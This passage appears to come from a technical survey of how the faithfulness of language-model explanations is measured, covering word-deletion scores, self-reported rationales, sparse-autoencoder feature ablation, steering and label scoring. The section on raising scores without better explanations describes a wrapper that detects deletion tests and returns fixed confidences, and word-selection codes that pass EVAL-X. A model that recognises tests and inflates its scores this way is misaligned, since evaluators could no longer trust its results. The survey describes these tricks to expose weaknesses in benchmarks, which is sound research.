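In the second case, deletion leaves "We an and, though the was", which no longer mentions any service or soup for the model to weigh. Heyen, Widdicombe and colleagues (2024), in *The Effect of Model Size on LLM Post-hoc Explainability via LIME*, note the same limit for highlighted words in general. In the third case, a tester could reasonably add "We'll come back" to the review and see whether the label changes, but neither formula covers additions. Deletion does work when the text states an absence, as in "nobody apologised".

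One way round the translation is to ignore what the rationale says and look at what the model used to write it. Ambsdorf (2022), in *Benchmarking Faithfulness*, did this for e-UG, a model that answers questions about images and explains its answers. One module of e-UG predicts the answer, and another, based on the language model GPT-2, writes the explanation. Ambsdorf first used an attribution method, Integrated Gradients, to find the inputs that mattered most for writing the explanation. The test then removes these inputs and measures how much the confidence in the answer falls:

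NLE-comprehensiveness = 1/K · Σₖ [mₐ(x)ⱼ − mₐ(x \ rₑₖ)ⱼ]

"NLE" stands for natural language explanation, and mₐ is the module that predicts the answer. The set rₑₖ contains the inputs most relevant to the explanation e, up to deletion size k. K is the number of deletion sizes, which are the same five percentages as in ERASER. NLE-sufficiency keeps rₑₖ instead of removing it. Ambsdorf calculates both scores separately for words and image features, replacing removed words with a padding marker and removed image features with zeros.

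If the explanation module wrote "The service was slow" because of *waited* and *hour*, and the answer also depended on these words, the rationale would score well without anyone having to interpret it. It would score just as well if the same words had led the module to write "The service was quick". Ambsdorf accepts that faithfulness requires relying on the same inputs, but that two processes can use the same inputs in different ways. Ambsdorf also has to assume that Integrated Gradients found the right inputs, since the scores depend on this.

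One score can be good while the other is poor. High NLE-comprehensiveness with high (poor) NLE-sufficiency suggests that the explanation module used important inputs but missed the context that gave them their effect. If both are low, the inputs it used were enough for the answer, but so were others that it ignored. Ambsdorf also measured the similarity between the inputs relevant to the answer and those relevant to the explanation, and found that it did not necessarily go together with either deletion score. All three measures are meant to measure whether the explanation uses the same inputs as the answer, but they can disagree, so any one alone is weak evidence.

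Internal features do not need this translation, because a tester can remove them from the activations directly and apply the same two formulas there.

### Word scores, quotations and redactions

In *Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?*, Huang, Mamidanna and colleagues (2023) gave ChatGPT 100 sentences from film reviews and had it score the importance of every word from −1 to 1. Asking for numbers avoided the need to translate a written explanation into scores. One prompt asked for the scores before the label and the other after it. They compared ChatGPT's scores with those from LIME and from occlusion, which deletes one word at a time and records the change in confidence. They ran both methods with the same prompts, since a different prompt in effect creates a different classifier.

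| Prompt | Explanation | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Labels changed by deleting the top word | Share of words deleted before the label changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores first | Occlusion | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.57 |
| Scores first | LIME | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.50 |
| Scores first | Model's own scores | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.55 |
| Label first | Occlusion | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0.64 |
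| Label first | LIME | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.56 |
| Label first | Model's own scores | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.56 |

In the last column, lower is better. The model's own scores had the best or joint best comprehensiveness with both prompts, and LIME had the best sufficiency. LIME needed 183 altered copies of a sentence on average and took about 20 minutes per explanation, whereas the model wrote its scores along with the label. Huang and colleagues concluded that such scores could substitute for LIME and require less computation.

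The near tie is hard to interpret. The comparison didn't include a random ranking, so we can't tell how comprehensiveness scores of 0.19 and 0.27 compare with chance. The explanations also differed greatly in which words they ranked as important, despite their similar faithfulness scores. Huang and colleagues suggest that the tests may have been too coarse to separate good explanations from bad ones, or that all three explanations may have been mediocre.

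There is good evidence that the tests were too coarse. ChatGPT did not give access to its probabilities, so Huang and colleagues used the confidence it wrote in its answer, which was usually a round number. For a review that called a film "one of the greatest", the stated confidence was 0.90. Deleting *greatest* lowered it only to 0.80, and it stayed there when little was left except "One of the, movies". With the scores-first prompt, deleting a single word made no difference for 82.6% of words. The model's importance scores were also rounded. With the same prompt, sentences averaged 18.2 words but only 2.72 distinct scores, so random tie-breaking decided much of the order of deletion.

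A stated confidence is coarse, and it is also the model's own report about its prediction, so comprehensiveness here measures whether two of the model's reports agree. This second problem disappears if a tester can read the model's probabilities. Even with those probabilities, another problem would remain, because asking for an explanation changed the classifier. ChatGPT labelled 92% of the sentences correctly when it gave no explanation, 85% when it scored the words first and 88% when it scored them afterwards.

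People seldom explain a judgement by scoring every word, and Huang and colleagues worried that this format might make the explanations less faithful. They also asked for a short list of the most important words, about a fifth of the sentence. The lists scored 0.10 and 0.11 on comprehensiveness with the two prompts, compared with 0.17 and 0.18 for LIME. The lists were ahead by 0.01 on sufficiency both times, so LIME had an advantage only on comprehensiveness.

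Randl, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Reliability of Self-Explanations in Large Language Models*, asked models for the phrases that had most influenced the label, which is closer to an ordinary rationale. They tested two sizes of Gemma and Llama 3 8B on 200 titles of food recalls, which the models sorted into six types of hazard, and on 200 excerpts from film reviews. A program found the first occurrence of each quoted phrase and gave all its tokens the same high importance. The researchers then masked the tokens in steps of 20%, once starting with the most important and once with the least important, and recorded how often the label changed. If the explanation is faithful, the label should change early in the first case and late in the second.

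On the food recalls, the quoted phrases were among the most faithful explanations across the models, along with passages marked by people and a gradient method that Randl and colleagues devised. On the film reviews, the human-marked passages again did well with the two larger models, but the quoted phrases did only about as well as the attention and gradient methods. The human-marked passages did well even though the people who chose them didn't know how the models worked. Randl and colleagues argue that quoted phrases score well because models imitate human judgement. If so, a model that relies on the same words a person would could pass the test without any access to its own computation.

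Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, tested explanations without using confidence scores. They asked a model to list the words without which nobody could determine a paragraph's sentiment, replaced those words with a redaction marker, and asked for the sentiment again in a new conversation. The model could answer "unknown", and the list passed if the model could no longer classify the paragraph. In a variant, the model redacted the paragraph itself. The score is the share of explanations that pass, counting only texts the model had originally classified correctly.

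The results depended on the model and the task. Llama 2 70B's lists of important words were faithful for a simple question-answering task and for judging whether one sentence follows from another, but not for film reviews. On the film reviews, the much smaller Mistral 7B was far better than any other model at listing the important words. When the models redacted the text themselves, Falcon 40B performed best on the reviews. Rewording the prompt made little difference for Llama 2 70B, the model used for that test.

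This pass rate and comprehensiveness can disagree about the same explanation. In the restaurant example, deleting *waited* and *hour* lowered the probability of "negative" from 0.90 to 0.30, giving a high comprehensiveness of 0.60. But the remaining text still praises the soup, so the model might now answer "positive", and the explanation would then fail the redaction check. A model could also pass the check by redacting the entire review, although Madsen, Chandar and Reddy did not see this happen. Sufficiency wouldn't detect this either, because keeping every word leaves the confidence unchanged.

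They conclude that users should not generally trust explanations of this kind, and they see no reason to trust free-form explanations more, since this method can't check them. However, low scores on word lists are only indirect evidence about free-form rationales, because a model may be bad at listing words and still describe its decision correctly in a sentence.

### Damaged texts and default labels

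Deleting words can leave a fragment such as "We an and nobody apologised", whose broken grammar can itself lower the model's confidence. The out-of-distribution objection is that the test uses the model's behaviour on texts unlike its training data to explain its behaviour on ordinary reviews.

The random rankings in ERASER give a rough idea of how large the problem might be. On film reviews, deleting random words lowered the confidence by only 0.058, but keeping only random words lowered it by 0.330. The second drop includes lost information as well as damage. Still, it suggests that sufficiency, which often leaves just a few disconnected words, is more exposed to the objection than comprehensiveness.

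*Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues, 2023) discusses two remedies that change the model's training. Hooker and colleagues delete the supposedly important features from the training and test data and then retrain the model. Hsia and colleagues object that the retrained model is not the one that needed explaining. Hase and colleagues add randomly masked copies of the training texts, so that masked text resembles what the model was trained on. This avoids the objection if developers train the model with masked text from the start, but it can't help with a model that is already in use.

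Madsen, Chandar and Reddy marked the gaps instead of closing them up, and said in the prompt that words might be missing. Accuracy on intact texts hardly changed when they left this instruction out, so the instruction did no harm. They also argue that a paragraph redacted by the model must be in-distribution for that model, and that the similar results for the two kinds of redaction show that masking causes no problems. This argument is weak because both versions contain the same marker, so any harm it did would affect both.

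Even a model that handles gaps perfectly must give some answer when the evidence is gone, and some models default to one label. When Randl and colleagues masked whole texts, Gemma 2B labeled every food recall "biological". About 30% of the recalls already had this label, so masking did not change it. An explanation of a "biological" label from Gemma 2B could therefore identify exactly the right words and still look unfaithful when the whole text is masked. Gemma 7B labeled 92% of the masked recalls "foreign bodies", while Llama 3 responded in 83% of cases that the text was missing. For film reviews, Llama 3 did so in only 19% of cases.

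The same problem arises systematically in natural language inference, where the task is to decide whether a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). If the premise is "A man is playing a guitar" and the hypothesis is "The man is famous", an explanation of the label "neutral" would reasonably name *famous*. Deleting that word leaves "The man is", which the premise still neither entails nor contradicts, so the label stays neutral and comprehensiveness is close to zero. Sufficiency could also be close to zero, because *famous* alone is neutral too, and almost any explanation would then look good on that metric.

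Heyen and colleagues tested LIME explanations for four sizes of DeBERTaV3, a language model, on 100 examples from each dataset. As expected, neutral pairs generally had lower comprehensiveness than contradictory pairs. They suggest that deletion often turns a neutral pair into another neutral pair, and conclude that the usefulness of comprehensiveness depends on the task. Reporting the score separately for each label, as they did, shows which labels are affected but does not produce a usable score for the neutral pairs.

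Comprehensiveness scores from different papers can be hard to compare. Heyen and colleagues report that average comprehensiveness on e-SNLI rose from 0.726 for their smallest model to 0.778 for their largest, compared with 0.437 for LIME in ERASER. But they used deletion sizes of 10%, 30% and 50%, and although they call the result an average, their printed formula adds the three drops without dividing by three. If they calculated it as printed, the average drop for the largest model was about 0.26.

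LIME's explanations of larger models did not agree more closely with the words that people had highlighted. Heyen and colleagues take this as a sign that LIME doesn't match the models' internal processes. That doesn't follow, because agreement with people doesn't measure faithfulness, as Jacovi and Goldberg argued.

### Raising the scores without better explanations

Fragments usually look different from complete texts, so a program can learn to recognise a deletion test. Hsia and colleagues used this to raise both scores while leaving the model's predictions on complete texts, and the explanations of them, unchanged. They trained a detector to distinguish complete texts, texts reduced to the explanation and texts without the explanation. For the last two types, it also had to recognise which label the model had originally predicted. The detector controls a wrapper around the original model:

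- If the text is complete, the wrapper passes it to the original model and returns that model's prediction.
- If only the words of the explanation are present, the wrapper returns a confidence of 1 for the original label.
- If these words are missing, the wrapper returns a confidence of 0 for the original label.

For the restaurant review, a perfect detector would raise comprehensiveness from 0.60 to 0.90 − 0 = 0.90 and improve sufficiency from 0.10 to 0.90 − 1 = −0.10, without changing the explanation (*waited* and *hour*). These are the best possible values for a prediction with a confidence of 0.90.

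Hsia and colleagues tested this on the ERASER datasets, with the top 10% of tokens as the explanation. The classifier's F1 score on the film reviews, a measure of accuracy, stayed at 92.4 in every case. Sufficiency appears here with the sign used in ERASER, which is the opposite of the sign that Hsia and colleagues use:

| Explanation of film reviews | Comprehensiveness before | Comprehensiveness after | Sufficiency before | Sufficiency after |
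|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.18 | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Random words | 0.01 | 0.65 | 0.06 | −0.12 |

With the wrapper, random words scored much higher on comprehensiveness than LIME did without it. Sufficiency changed less because it had less room to improve. The original model's average confidence was already 85.8% when given only the explanation, but it was still 77.7% with the explanation removed and could fall much further. Some scores remained short of their limits because the detector was imperfect.

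Comprehensiveness correctly describes the wrapped model, which does react strongly to the deletions, and the wrapper does not affect a comparison between two explanations of the same unaltered model. Both points defend the scores, but they also limit what the scores can be used for. Hsia and colleagues are concerned with benchmarks, which exist so that developers will try to improve their results. A developer who can choose the model as well as the explanation method can get a better score by changing how the model treats fragments. Training on masked text might have the same effect by accident.

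A related trick works on models that first select some words and then predict the label from those words alone. The selector could make the whole decision and encode it in its selection, for example by selecting a full stop for positive reviews and a comma for negative ones. Keeping only the full stop would leave the prediction unchanged, so sufficiency would be excellent. DeYoung and colleagues regarded such models as faithful by construction and did not calculate comprehensiveness or sufficiency for them.

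Jethani and colleagues designed the EVAL-X test to catch such codes. They train a separate model on randomly masked texts and check whether it can recover the correct label from the selected words. The separate model should fail if those words carry only a private code. Hsia and colleagues passed this test by selecting words that were especially common in training reviews with the predicted label. Their method used only that label and word counts, and no other information about how the classifier had reached its decision. With ten such words per film review, the separate model was right in 83.7% of cases, compared with 92.5% for the classifier on the full reviews. This was within the 10% drop that Hsia and colleagues allowed before counting an explanation as a code. A language model could pass the same way if it chose a label and then quoted whichever words fit that label best.

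## Ablation tests on internal features

Both deletion scores also apply to internal features. Comprehensiveness is the drop in confidence when the tester ablates the named features, and sufficiency is the drop when the tester keeps only those features.

### Two scores with two baselines

Let h be the activation vector at the layer where the SAE is attached, and let ĥ be the SAE's reconstruction of it, which leaves out the error term. Let R be the set of named features. To ablate R, the tester runs the model up to that layer, sets the features in R to zero, rebuilds the vector from the remaining features and lets the later layers finish the run. If p(·) is the resulting probability of the original label, the scores are

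comprehensiveness = p(baseline) − p(ĥ without R)

sufficiency = p(baseline) − p(R alone)

The baseline can be h or ĥ. Suppose the explanation of the restaurant review names the features "complaint about delay" and "contrast", and four runs give these results:

| What the later layers receive | Probability of "negative" |
|---|---|
| The original activation | 0.90 |
| The full SAE reconstruction | 0.84 |
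| The reconstruction without the two named features | 0.40 |
| The two named features alone | 0.55 |

Comprehensiveness is 0.50 and sufficiency is 0.35 when measured from the original activation, but 0.44 and 0.29 when measured from the reconstruction. Both scores differ by 0.06 because the reconstruction is an imperfect copy of the activation, and substituting it lowers the probability before the tester ablates anything.

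If the baseline is the original activation, the SAE's error counts as an effect of the features. This makes sufficiency look worse and comprehensiveness look better, so a bad SAE can make its features seem important. If another SAE's reconstruction gave a probability of 0.60, and ablating two of its features lowered this to 0.40, comprehensiveness would still be 0.50, although ablating the features caused only 0.20 of the drop. Measuring from the reconstruction avoids this problem, but the scores then describe a model with an SAE inserted, which assigns the label a lower probability than the original model does.

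When Hoang and colleagues test how ablation affects accuracy, they add the original error back after removing the features. When they study how a feature's effect varies between texts, they leave the error out of both runs. Either way, the two runs differ only in the features. The two methods can still give different results, because the later layers are non-linear and receive different activations under each method. Adding the error back is harder to justify when testing sufficiency, because the error may contain information about the decision that no feature captures, and the named features would then get credit for it.

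A tester can't judge the size of this problem from the usual measures of reconstruction quality. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) describes SAEs that explained 99.96% of the variance in the activations of Qwen-2.5-7B. Nearly all of that variance lay along a single direction, and the SAEs left 33% of the variance outside it unexplained. When an SAE reproduces the dominant direction almost perfectly, the reported error understates the error elsewhere by a factor of about 1/(1 − w), where w is the share of variance along that direction.

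A reconstruction can also be far from the original activation without doing much visible harm to the model's output. Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, divided the distance between the reconstruction and the original activation by the length of the original. The result for the SAEs on GPT-2 Small was 1.64, whereas replacing the activation with zeros would have given 1. Yet across the models and methods they checked, text generated from reconstructed activations was generally about as coherent as normal text. Running the model on the reconstruction, as in the second row of the table, is the reliable way to find out how it affects a decision.

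### Features beside words

In the deletion tests on the same review, the words *waited* and *hour* scored 0.60 on comprehensiveness and 0.10 on sufficiency, also from an original probability of 0.90. The two features scored worse on both metrics with either baseline, but this doesn't show that the words are the more faithful explanation.

The two explanations include different amounts of evidence. Two words are a sixth of a twelve-word review. If each word were one token, an SAE with 64 active features per token, as in Delisle and Tan, would produce 768 active values for the review. Ablating two features on every token would change at most 24 of them, or about 3%. The tester could ablate a sixth of the features instead, but they may not contain as much information as a sixth of the words.

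The number of features needed to express one idea also depends on the SAE. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2024) studied how GPT-2 Small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to". One property the model uses is which name came first. The paper's SAEs tended to split this two-valued property into ten or more features, each active on a small fraction of the sentences. An explanation that named two of these features could get a low comprehensiveness score even if the order of the names had decided the answer.

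The tester also has to choose a replacement value for the feature, either zero or its average, and this choice has no exact equivalent in text. Makelov and colleagues use the average activation as their reference because averaging keeps what all the sentences share, such as grammar, and cancels out their differences. Zero and the average are almost the same for a feature that is active in 2% of reviews, but setting a feature to zero when it is active in every review might remove something the model needs to process any review.

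The effect of an ablation also depends on the layer. Deleting *hour* from the text keeps every layer from using it, whereas by the time a feature is ablated halfway through the network, earlier layers may already have copied the same information into other features or to other tokens. Near the output, the activations may represent little besides the label, so ablating a feature there can come close to deleting the answer. Le Bail and colleagues take their concepts from the second-to-last block of some models and the last layer before the classifier in others, where large effects are presumably easier to find.

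Other parts of the model can also compensate for an ablation. The part of GPT-2 Small that completes the sentences about Mary and John includes backup components, which can take over when the main ones fail. Ablating a feature that drove the original decision could therefore have little effect. Makelov and colleagues intervene on groups of components together, including the backups. Words can be redundant too, but a tester can see that by reading what remains. For example, *nobody apologised* still suggests a complaint after *waited* and *hour* are removed.

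Subtracting a random baseline from each score, as in the earlier comparison of features and words, accounts for some of these differences. It doesn't account for compensation or make a middle layer equivalent to the input.

### Whole dictionaries and single concepts

Some ablation studies use "sufficiency" for a test of the whole SAE rather than of named features. Makelov and colleagues replace the activations in part of the network with their SAE reconstructions and measure the logit difference, which is the log-probability of the right name (Mary) minus that of the wrong one (John). They divide this by the logit difference in the unaltered model, so a sufficiency of 1 is ideal and higher values are usually better, whereas lower values are better for ERASER's sufficiency score.

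Their necessity test removes the reconstruction and puts the average activation in its place, leaving the average plus the error term. If the SAE has captured everything relevant to the task, the model should now do as badly as with the average alone. They score this as

necessity = 1 − |D(average) − D(removed)| / |D(average) − D(original)|

where D is the logit difference. The original value for GPT-2 Small is about 3.3. If the average activation gave 0.3 and removing the reconstruction gave 0.9, necessity would be 1 − 0.6/3.0 = 0.80. The missing 0.20 would mean that the error term still carried some information about the names.

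Makelov and colleagues built dictionaries by hand to compare with the SAEs. For each name and word order, they averaged the activations over all sentences with that property and subtracted the overall average. These dictionaries scored well on both tests with only three active features per activation. SAEs trained on sentences from the same task did significantly worse, and those trained on general web text did worse still.

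Makelov and colleagues also tried to change a name or the word order inside the model by exchanging features. Where the results were clear, swapping a single hand-built feature led to the same prediction as inserting the activation from a sentence that had actually been changed more than 80% of the time. With the web-text SAEs, they often had to change 32 or more features to get a noticeable effect. As a control, they trained SAEs on the task's sentences with directions fixed at random values, and these did about as well as the web-text SAEs. They hadn't tuned their SAEs thoroughly, and they studied only one task in one small model. Even so, the result shows that directions with no learned meaning can produce some of the effects a tester might attribute to features.

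An SAE can also lack a feature for one of the causes of a model's output. At one point in the network, removing information about either name changed the logit difference by about 0.5. The SAEs learned clear features for the name that was the right answer but few for the other name. An explanation based on such an SAE would leave out a cause, and ablating the features it included couldn't reveal the omission.

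Le Bail and colleagues tested concepts from text classifiers, using label changes instead of logit differences. Their completeness score is the share of texts whose predicted label stays the same when the reconstruction replaces the activation. To measure the effect of a single concept, they start from the reconstruction, set the concept to zero and count how often the label changes among the texts where the concept was active. They extracted 20 concepts with each of five methods from seven models on four datasets of news, film reviews and tweets. These are the averages over the datasets for the smallest and largest models:

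| Method | BERT: labels kept by the reconstruction | BERT: labels changed by removing a concept | Llama 3.1 8B: labels kept by the reconstruction | Llama 3.1 8B: labels changed by removing a concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICA | 99.5% | 2.5% | 93.6% | 3.7% |
| ConceptSHAP | 96.5% | 6.6% | 89.2% | 2.4% |
| HI-Concept | 99.3% | 29.7% | 98.3% | 7.3% |
| TopK SAE | 97.4% | 2.0% | 88.9% | 16.0% |
| ClassifSAE | 97.7% | 9.9% | 96.4% | 17.6% |

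ICA splits the activations into statistically independent components. On BERT, its 20 components together preserved almost every label, but removing one rarely changed the label. All its components are active on every text, so the other 19 were probably enough to preserve it. A high completeness score is therefore weak evidence that any particular concept mattered.

HI-Concept had by far the largest effects on BERT. Its training objective includes an estimate of this same effect, so the score partly reflects that training. Its concepts were harder to interpret. On BERT, the texts that activated the same concept were much less alike with HI-Concept (standardised similarity 0.18) than with ClassifSAE (0.45), Le Bail and colleagues' own method, which trains an SAE together with a classifier. The comparison didn't include random directions, so it doesn't show how many labels would have changed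 after removing an arbitrary part of the activation.

### Random controls and unstable features

Hoang and colleagues did include random controls. In their Word Content task, the prompt assigns labels to sets of trigger words. For example, *produce* and *smell* might stand for the label *find*. The model then sees one of these sets among unrelated words and has to give the right label. They used SAEs with about 65,000 features on the middle layer of Gemma-2-2B and selected features active at the last token in at least 90% of the examples. They ablated all of the selected features together at that token, keeping the reconstruction error. As a control, they ablated the same number of other features with similar frequency and strength, and repeated this 20 times.

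| Type of SAE | Features ablated | Accuracy after ablation | Average accuracy after ablating random features |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 25 | 76.5% | 93.4% |
| TopK | 9 | 18.4% | 93.6% |
| Matryoshka Batch TopK | 14 | 19.9% | 94.7% |

The tests used only examples that the model had originally answered correctly, so accuracy started at 100%. Ablating nine selected TopK features lowered it by 81.6 points, 75.2 points more than ablating random features did. Ablating selected features also lowered accuracy more than ablating random ones for the other two SAEs and in all three other tasks, which is good evidence that the selected features contribute to the model's performance.

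The type of SAE made a large difference, however. With the ReLU SAE, ablating 25 features in the same model, layer and task lowered accuracy by only 16.9 points more than the control did. The result of comparing a stated rationale with internal features would therefore depend on which SAE the features came from.

These features also explain the task better than they explain any one answer. Hoang and colleagues selected them because they were active in nearly every example, whatever the right label was, so they can't explain why the model answered *find* in one case and another label in the next. The equivalent in the restaurant example would be a feature that is active whenever the text is a review. Ablating it might lower the probability of "negative" from 0.90 to 0.40, which is excellent comprehensiveness, without explaining why the model chose that label. A tester could ablate the same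 feature in positive reviews, and if the probability of the correct label falls just as much, the feature doesn't favour "negative".

A large ablation effect can be an artifact of the SAE. Delisle and Tan ranked features by how much the model's predictions worsened when they set each one to zero. They trained a second SAE on the same data with a different random starting point and looked for matching features, defined as directions with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. For GPT-2, an average of 47 of the 50 most important features had no match, compared with about 27 of 50 random features. One would expect the opposite, since the features that matter most to the model should be the easiest to find again.

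Delisle and Tan trace this to the dominant direction in the activations. Suppose an activation is (10, 0), where the first number is its position along that direction. An SAE can build it from one feature, or from two that contribute (5, 3) and (5, −3). Removing the second feature leaves (5, 3). The 3 was not in the original activation and appears only because the second feature's −3 no longer cancels it. Another SAE might use different pairs, so the same features don't recur. When Delisle and Tan removed only the part of each top feature that lay outside the dominant direction, this still caused 88–100% of the average damage in the four models they tested this way. Adding the reconstruction error back wouldn't help, because the edit subtracts the same vector in either case.

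Training the SAE on activations without the dominant direction, and adding that direction back afterwards, largely solved the problem. In the affected models, the share of the top 50 features that recurred rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. The problem was much smaller in the two Gemma models to begin with. In Gemma-2-2B, which Hoang and colleagues used, 87% of the top features recurred, so this artefact probably doesn't explain their results. For other models, a tester should check whether the named features reappear in a second SAE before treating a high comprehensiveness score as evidence about the model.

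### Steering as a test of explanations

A tester can also strengthen a feature instead of removing it, and check whether the output changes as the feature's label suggests. Bhalla and colleagues used this approach to compare SAEs with three other ways of reading activations. Logit lens converts an activation into scores for every token in the vocabulary, and tuned lens adds a learned correction. A probe is a small classifier trained to detect one concept. For each method, they worked out how to turn an edited reading back into an activation, so they could, for example, strengthen "coffee" and let the model continue generating text.

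The experiment covered ten topics, including coffee, yoga and San Francisco, and used 210 open-ended prompts such as "In ten years, I hope to have accomplished". An intervention succeeded if the topic appeared in the next 30 tokens. A language model rated the text's coherence, and its ratings agreed well with people's. Logit lens and tuned lens had success rates of about 0.5 and 0.6 while coherence stayed within one point of normal. SAEs and probes generally did worse. Asking the model to write about the topic gave a better combination of success and coherence than any of the four methods, in the models that could follow such a request.

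This test favours the two lenses because their features are tokens and success means that a particular word or phrase appears. Raising the score for *coffee* is a direct way to make the model write "coffee", whereas an SAE feature might concern coffee without promoting the word.

More importantly, steering tests what a feature can do, not what it did. To raise a topic, Bhalla and colleagues set its feature to a multiple of the strongest value present, even if the topic played no part in the model's original answer. In the restaurant example, strengthening "complaint about delay" might turn a positive review negative. The feature could still have had no influence on the review about the soup, because it might have been inactive or other features might already have determined the label.

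Two further results make it hard to treat steering success as faithfulness. Prompting worked best, but a prompt is not an explanation. The SAEs and the lenses also pushed the activation in nearly perpendicular directions, even when all of them produced the topic. If different edits have the same visible effect, the success of one edit doesn't show that the model normally uses that direction.

### The label and the cause

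An internal-feature explanation contains the claims that the label correctly describes the feature and that the feature drove the decision. These claims correspond to the semantic and causal faithfulness that Madsen and colleagues distinguish. Ablation tests only whether the feature drove the decision, because it edits a direction in the activations without using the label.

Suppose the feature actually responds to any length of time. It may have become important because most reviews in the training data that mentioned hours or minutes were complaints. The label "complaint about delay" would then be wrong, but it would fit the restaurant review perfectly. Other texts show the mistake:

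| Text | Actual strength of the feature | Strength predicted from "complaint about delay" | Strength predicted from "length of time" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "We waited an hour." | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| "The service was painfully slow." | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| "We happily stayed for three hours." | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| "The soup was good." | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The correlation between actual and predicted strength is 0 for the first label and 1 for the second. Both labels belong to the same feature, so they have the same ablation score. But the first suggests that the classifier reacts to bad service, while the second suggests that it might label a review negative because the guests enjoyed themselves for three hours.

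Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, score labels in this way, but token by token. They give a label to a language model, which predicts how strongly the feature will respond to each token of a text. The score is

label score(E) = average over texts of corr(a, âᴱ)

where E is the label, a is the feature's actual strength on each token and âᴱ is the predicted strength. They call the predicting model a simulator, although it predicts the activity of a feature and not the answers of the model being explained. A label score is therefore a different quantity from the scores in simulation tests of explanations.

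They tested this on 1,550 features of Llama-3.1-8B, scoring labels on a scale where 100 is a perfect correlation. Existing labels from Neuronpedia, a public database of SAE features, scored 43.3. Labels written by a copy of Llama-3.1-8B that they had trained on labels of this kind scored 45.1. Giving each feature the label of the most similar feature in the training data scored 33.7, only about ten points below the existing labels. The predicting model makes mistakes of its own, so the scores may be lower than the labels deserve, but they are far too low to take a label's accuracy for granted.

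Makelov and colleagues use a different label score, which considers only whether a feature is active. Precision is the share of texts activating the feature that fit the label, and recall is the share of texts fitting the label that activate the feature. They combine the two as

F₁ = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

In the table, the label "complaint about delay" fits two texts, and the feature is active on one of them. The feature is also active on one text that the label doesn't fit. Precision and recall are both 0.5, so F₁ is 0.5, although the correlation was 0. The same wrong label can therefore get different scores depending on the formula. F₁ also ignores how strongly the feature responds, so a useful label could get a low score if the feature is weakly active everywhere and strongly active only on complaints.

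Makelov and colleagues then tested whether the features with good labels were also the ones the model relied on. They removed every feature without a good label and checked whether the model could still complete the sentences, then did the reverse, removing only the features with good labels. With an F₁ threshold of 0.6 for a good label, the well-labelled features often accounted for much of the model's performance in the SAEs trained on the task. This rules out that the model depends mainly on features nobody can describe. It doesn't show that the label captures the part of the feature that matters, because a label with an F₁ of 0.6 can still disagree with the feature on many texts.

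Steering depends more directly on the label, because the tester uses it to decide which change in the output counts as success. Bhalla and colleagues blame many of the SAEs' failures on bad labels. One feature labelled as references to coffee was sometimes about beans and coffee beans, so strengthening it only sometimes made the model mention coffee. But a failed steering attempt doesn't show whether the label was wrong or the feature was weak. Label scores and ablation scores can distinguish these explanations if researchers report them separately. Averaging a label score of 0 with a comprehensiveness of 0.50 would give 0.25, which would hide that the explanation misdescribes the cause.

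### Predicting the output without ablation

Kumar and Ahuja argue that researchers should stop using deletion tests for concepts. They compared six such tests from five methods for explaining vision models. Four of the tests removed parts of the image, one changed the model's weights and one set the concepts to zero, as in the feature ablations above. Each paper that introduced a new explanation method also introduced its own faithfulness measure, so readers couldn't tell from the reported scores which method was best.

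One of their objections is that nobody knows what value would delete a concept. Setting a concept to zero would work only if this erased it completely without affecting any other, and studies of input attributions have found that common replacement values don't guarantee this. Averaging over the concept's plausible values would be more accurate, but it takes far more computation. Deletion can also put the model in states it never normally reaches. Earlier research on attributions showed that someone can alter a model's behaviour on similarly unnatural inputs to hide its dependence on undesirable features, much as the wrapper in the deletion tests detected damaged texts.

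Their alternative leaves the model alone and scores how well a simple stand-in predicts its output from the explanation. The stand-in must use every part of the explanation, and the score must cover all the possible outputs and not just the top label. They use the weighted sum described earlier, which can be written as

ŷᵢ = Σₖ αᵢₖ cᵢₖ

Here ŷᵢ is the predicted raw score for label i, cᵢₖ is the strength of the k-th concept found for that label, and αᵢₖ is its importance. In the restaurant example, suppose "complaint about delay" has a strength of 3 and an importance of 0.5, and "contrast" has a strength of 2 and an importance of 0.2. The stand-in predicts 3 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.2 = 1.9 for "negative". If the model's real score is 2.0, the error is 0.1. If the explanation had swapped the two importances, the prediction would have been 1.6 and the error 0.4.

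The weighted sum suits the last layer of a classifier, where Kumar and Ahuja use it, because the model calculates a weighted sum there. A perfect explanation can therefore get a perfect score. Most SAE studies examine earlier layers, which are followed by non-linear computation. A simple stand-in for that computation, such as a weighted sum, could fail even if the explanation had identified the right features, while a more complex one might succeed with the wrong features. A stand-in tested only on ordinary inputs could also do well with features that only correlate with the decision. An association between a feature and the label is often enough for prediction, but Guo, Li and Chen found that it can be a poor indicator of the effect of ablating the feature.

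The weighted sum also doesn't meet the requirement to use every part of the explanation. It uses the strengths and importances but not the labels, so, like an ablation test, it can't detect a wrong label. A stand-in that uses the labels could, but it would need to be able to process their meaning.

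## Simulation tests of stated rationales and input attributions

In a simulation test, a simulator (a person or a language model) reads the explanation and predicts the explained model's answers to other inputs. The explanation's score depends on how accurate these predictions are. The simulator can read a rationale unchanged, while an input attribution only needs to be put into a sentence first.

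### The protocol

A typical test has five steps:

1. The model answers a question and explains its answer.
2. The tester chooses a related input, the counterfactual.
3. The simulator sees the original question, the model's answer and the counterfactual, and predicts how the model will answer the counterfactual.
4. The simulator predicts again, this time with the explanation in view.
5. The model answers the counterfactual, and the tester compares both predictions with that answer.

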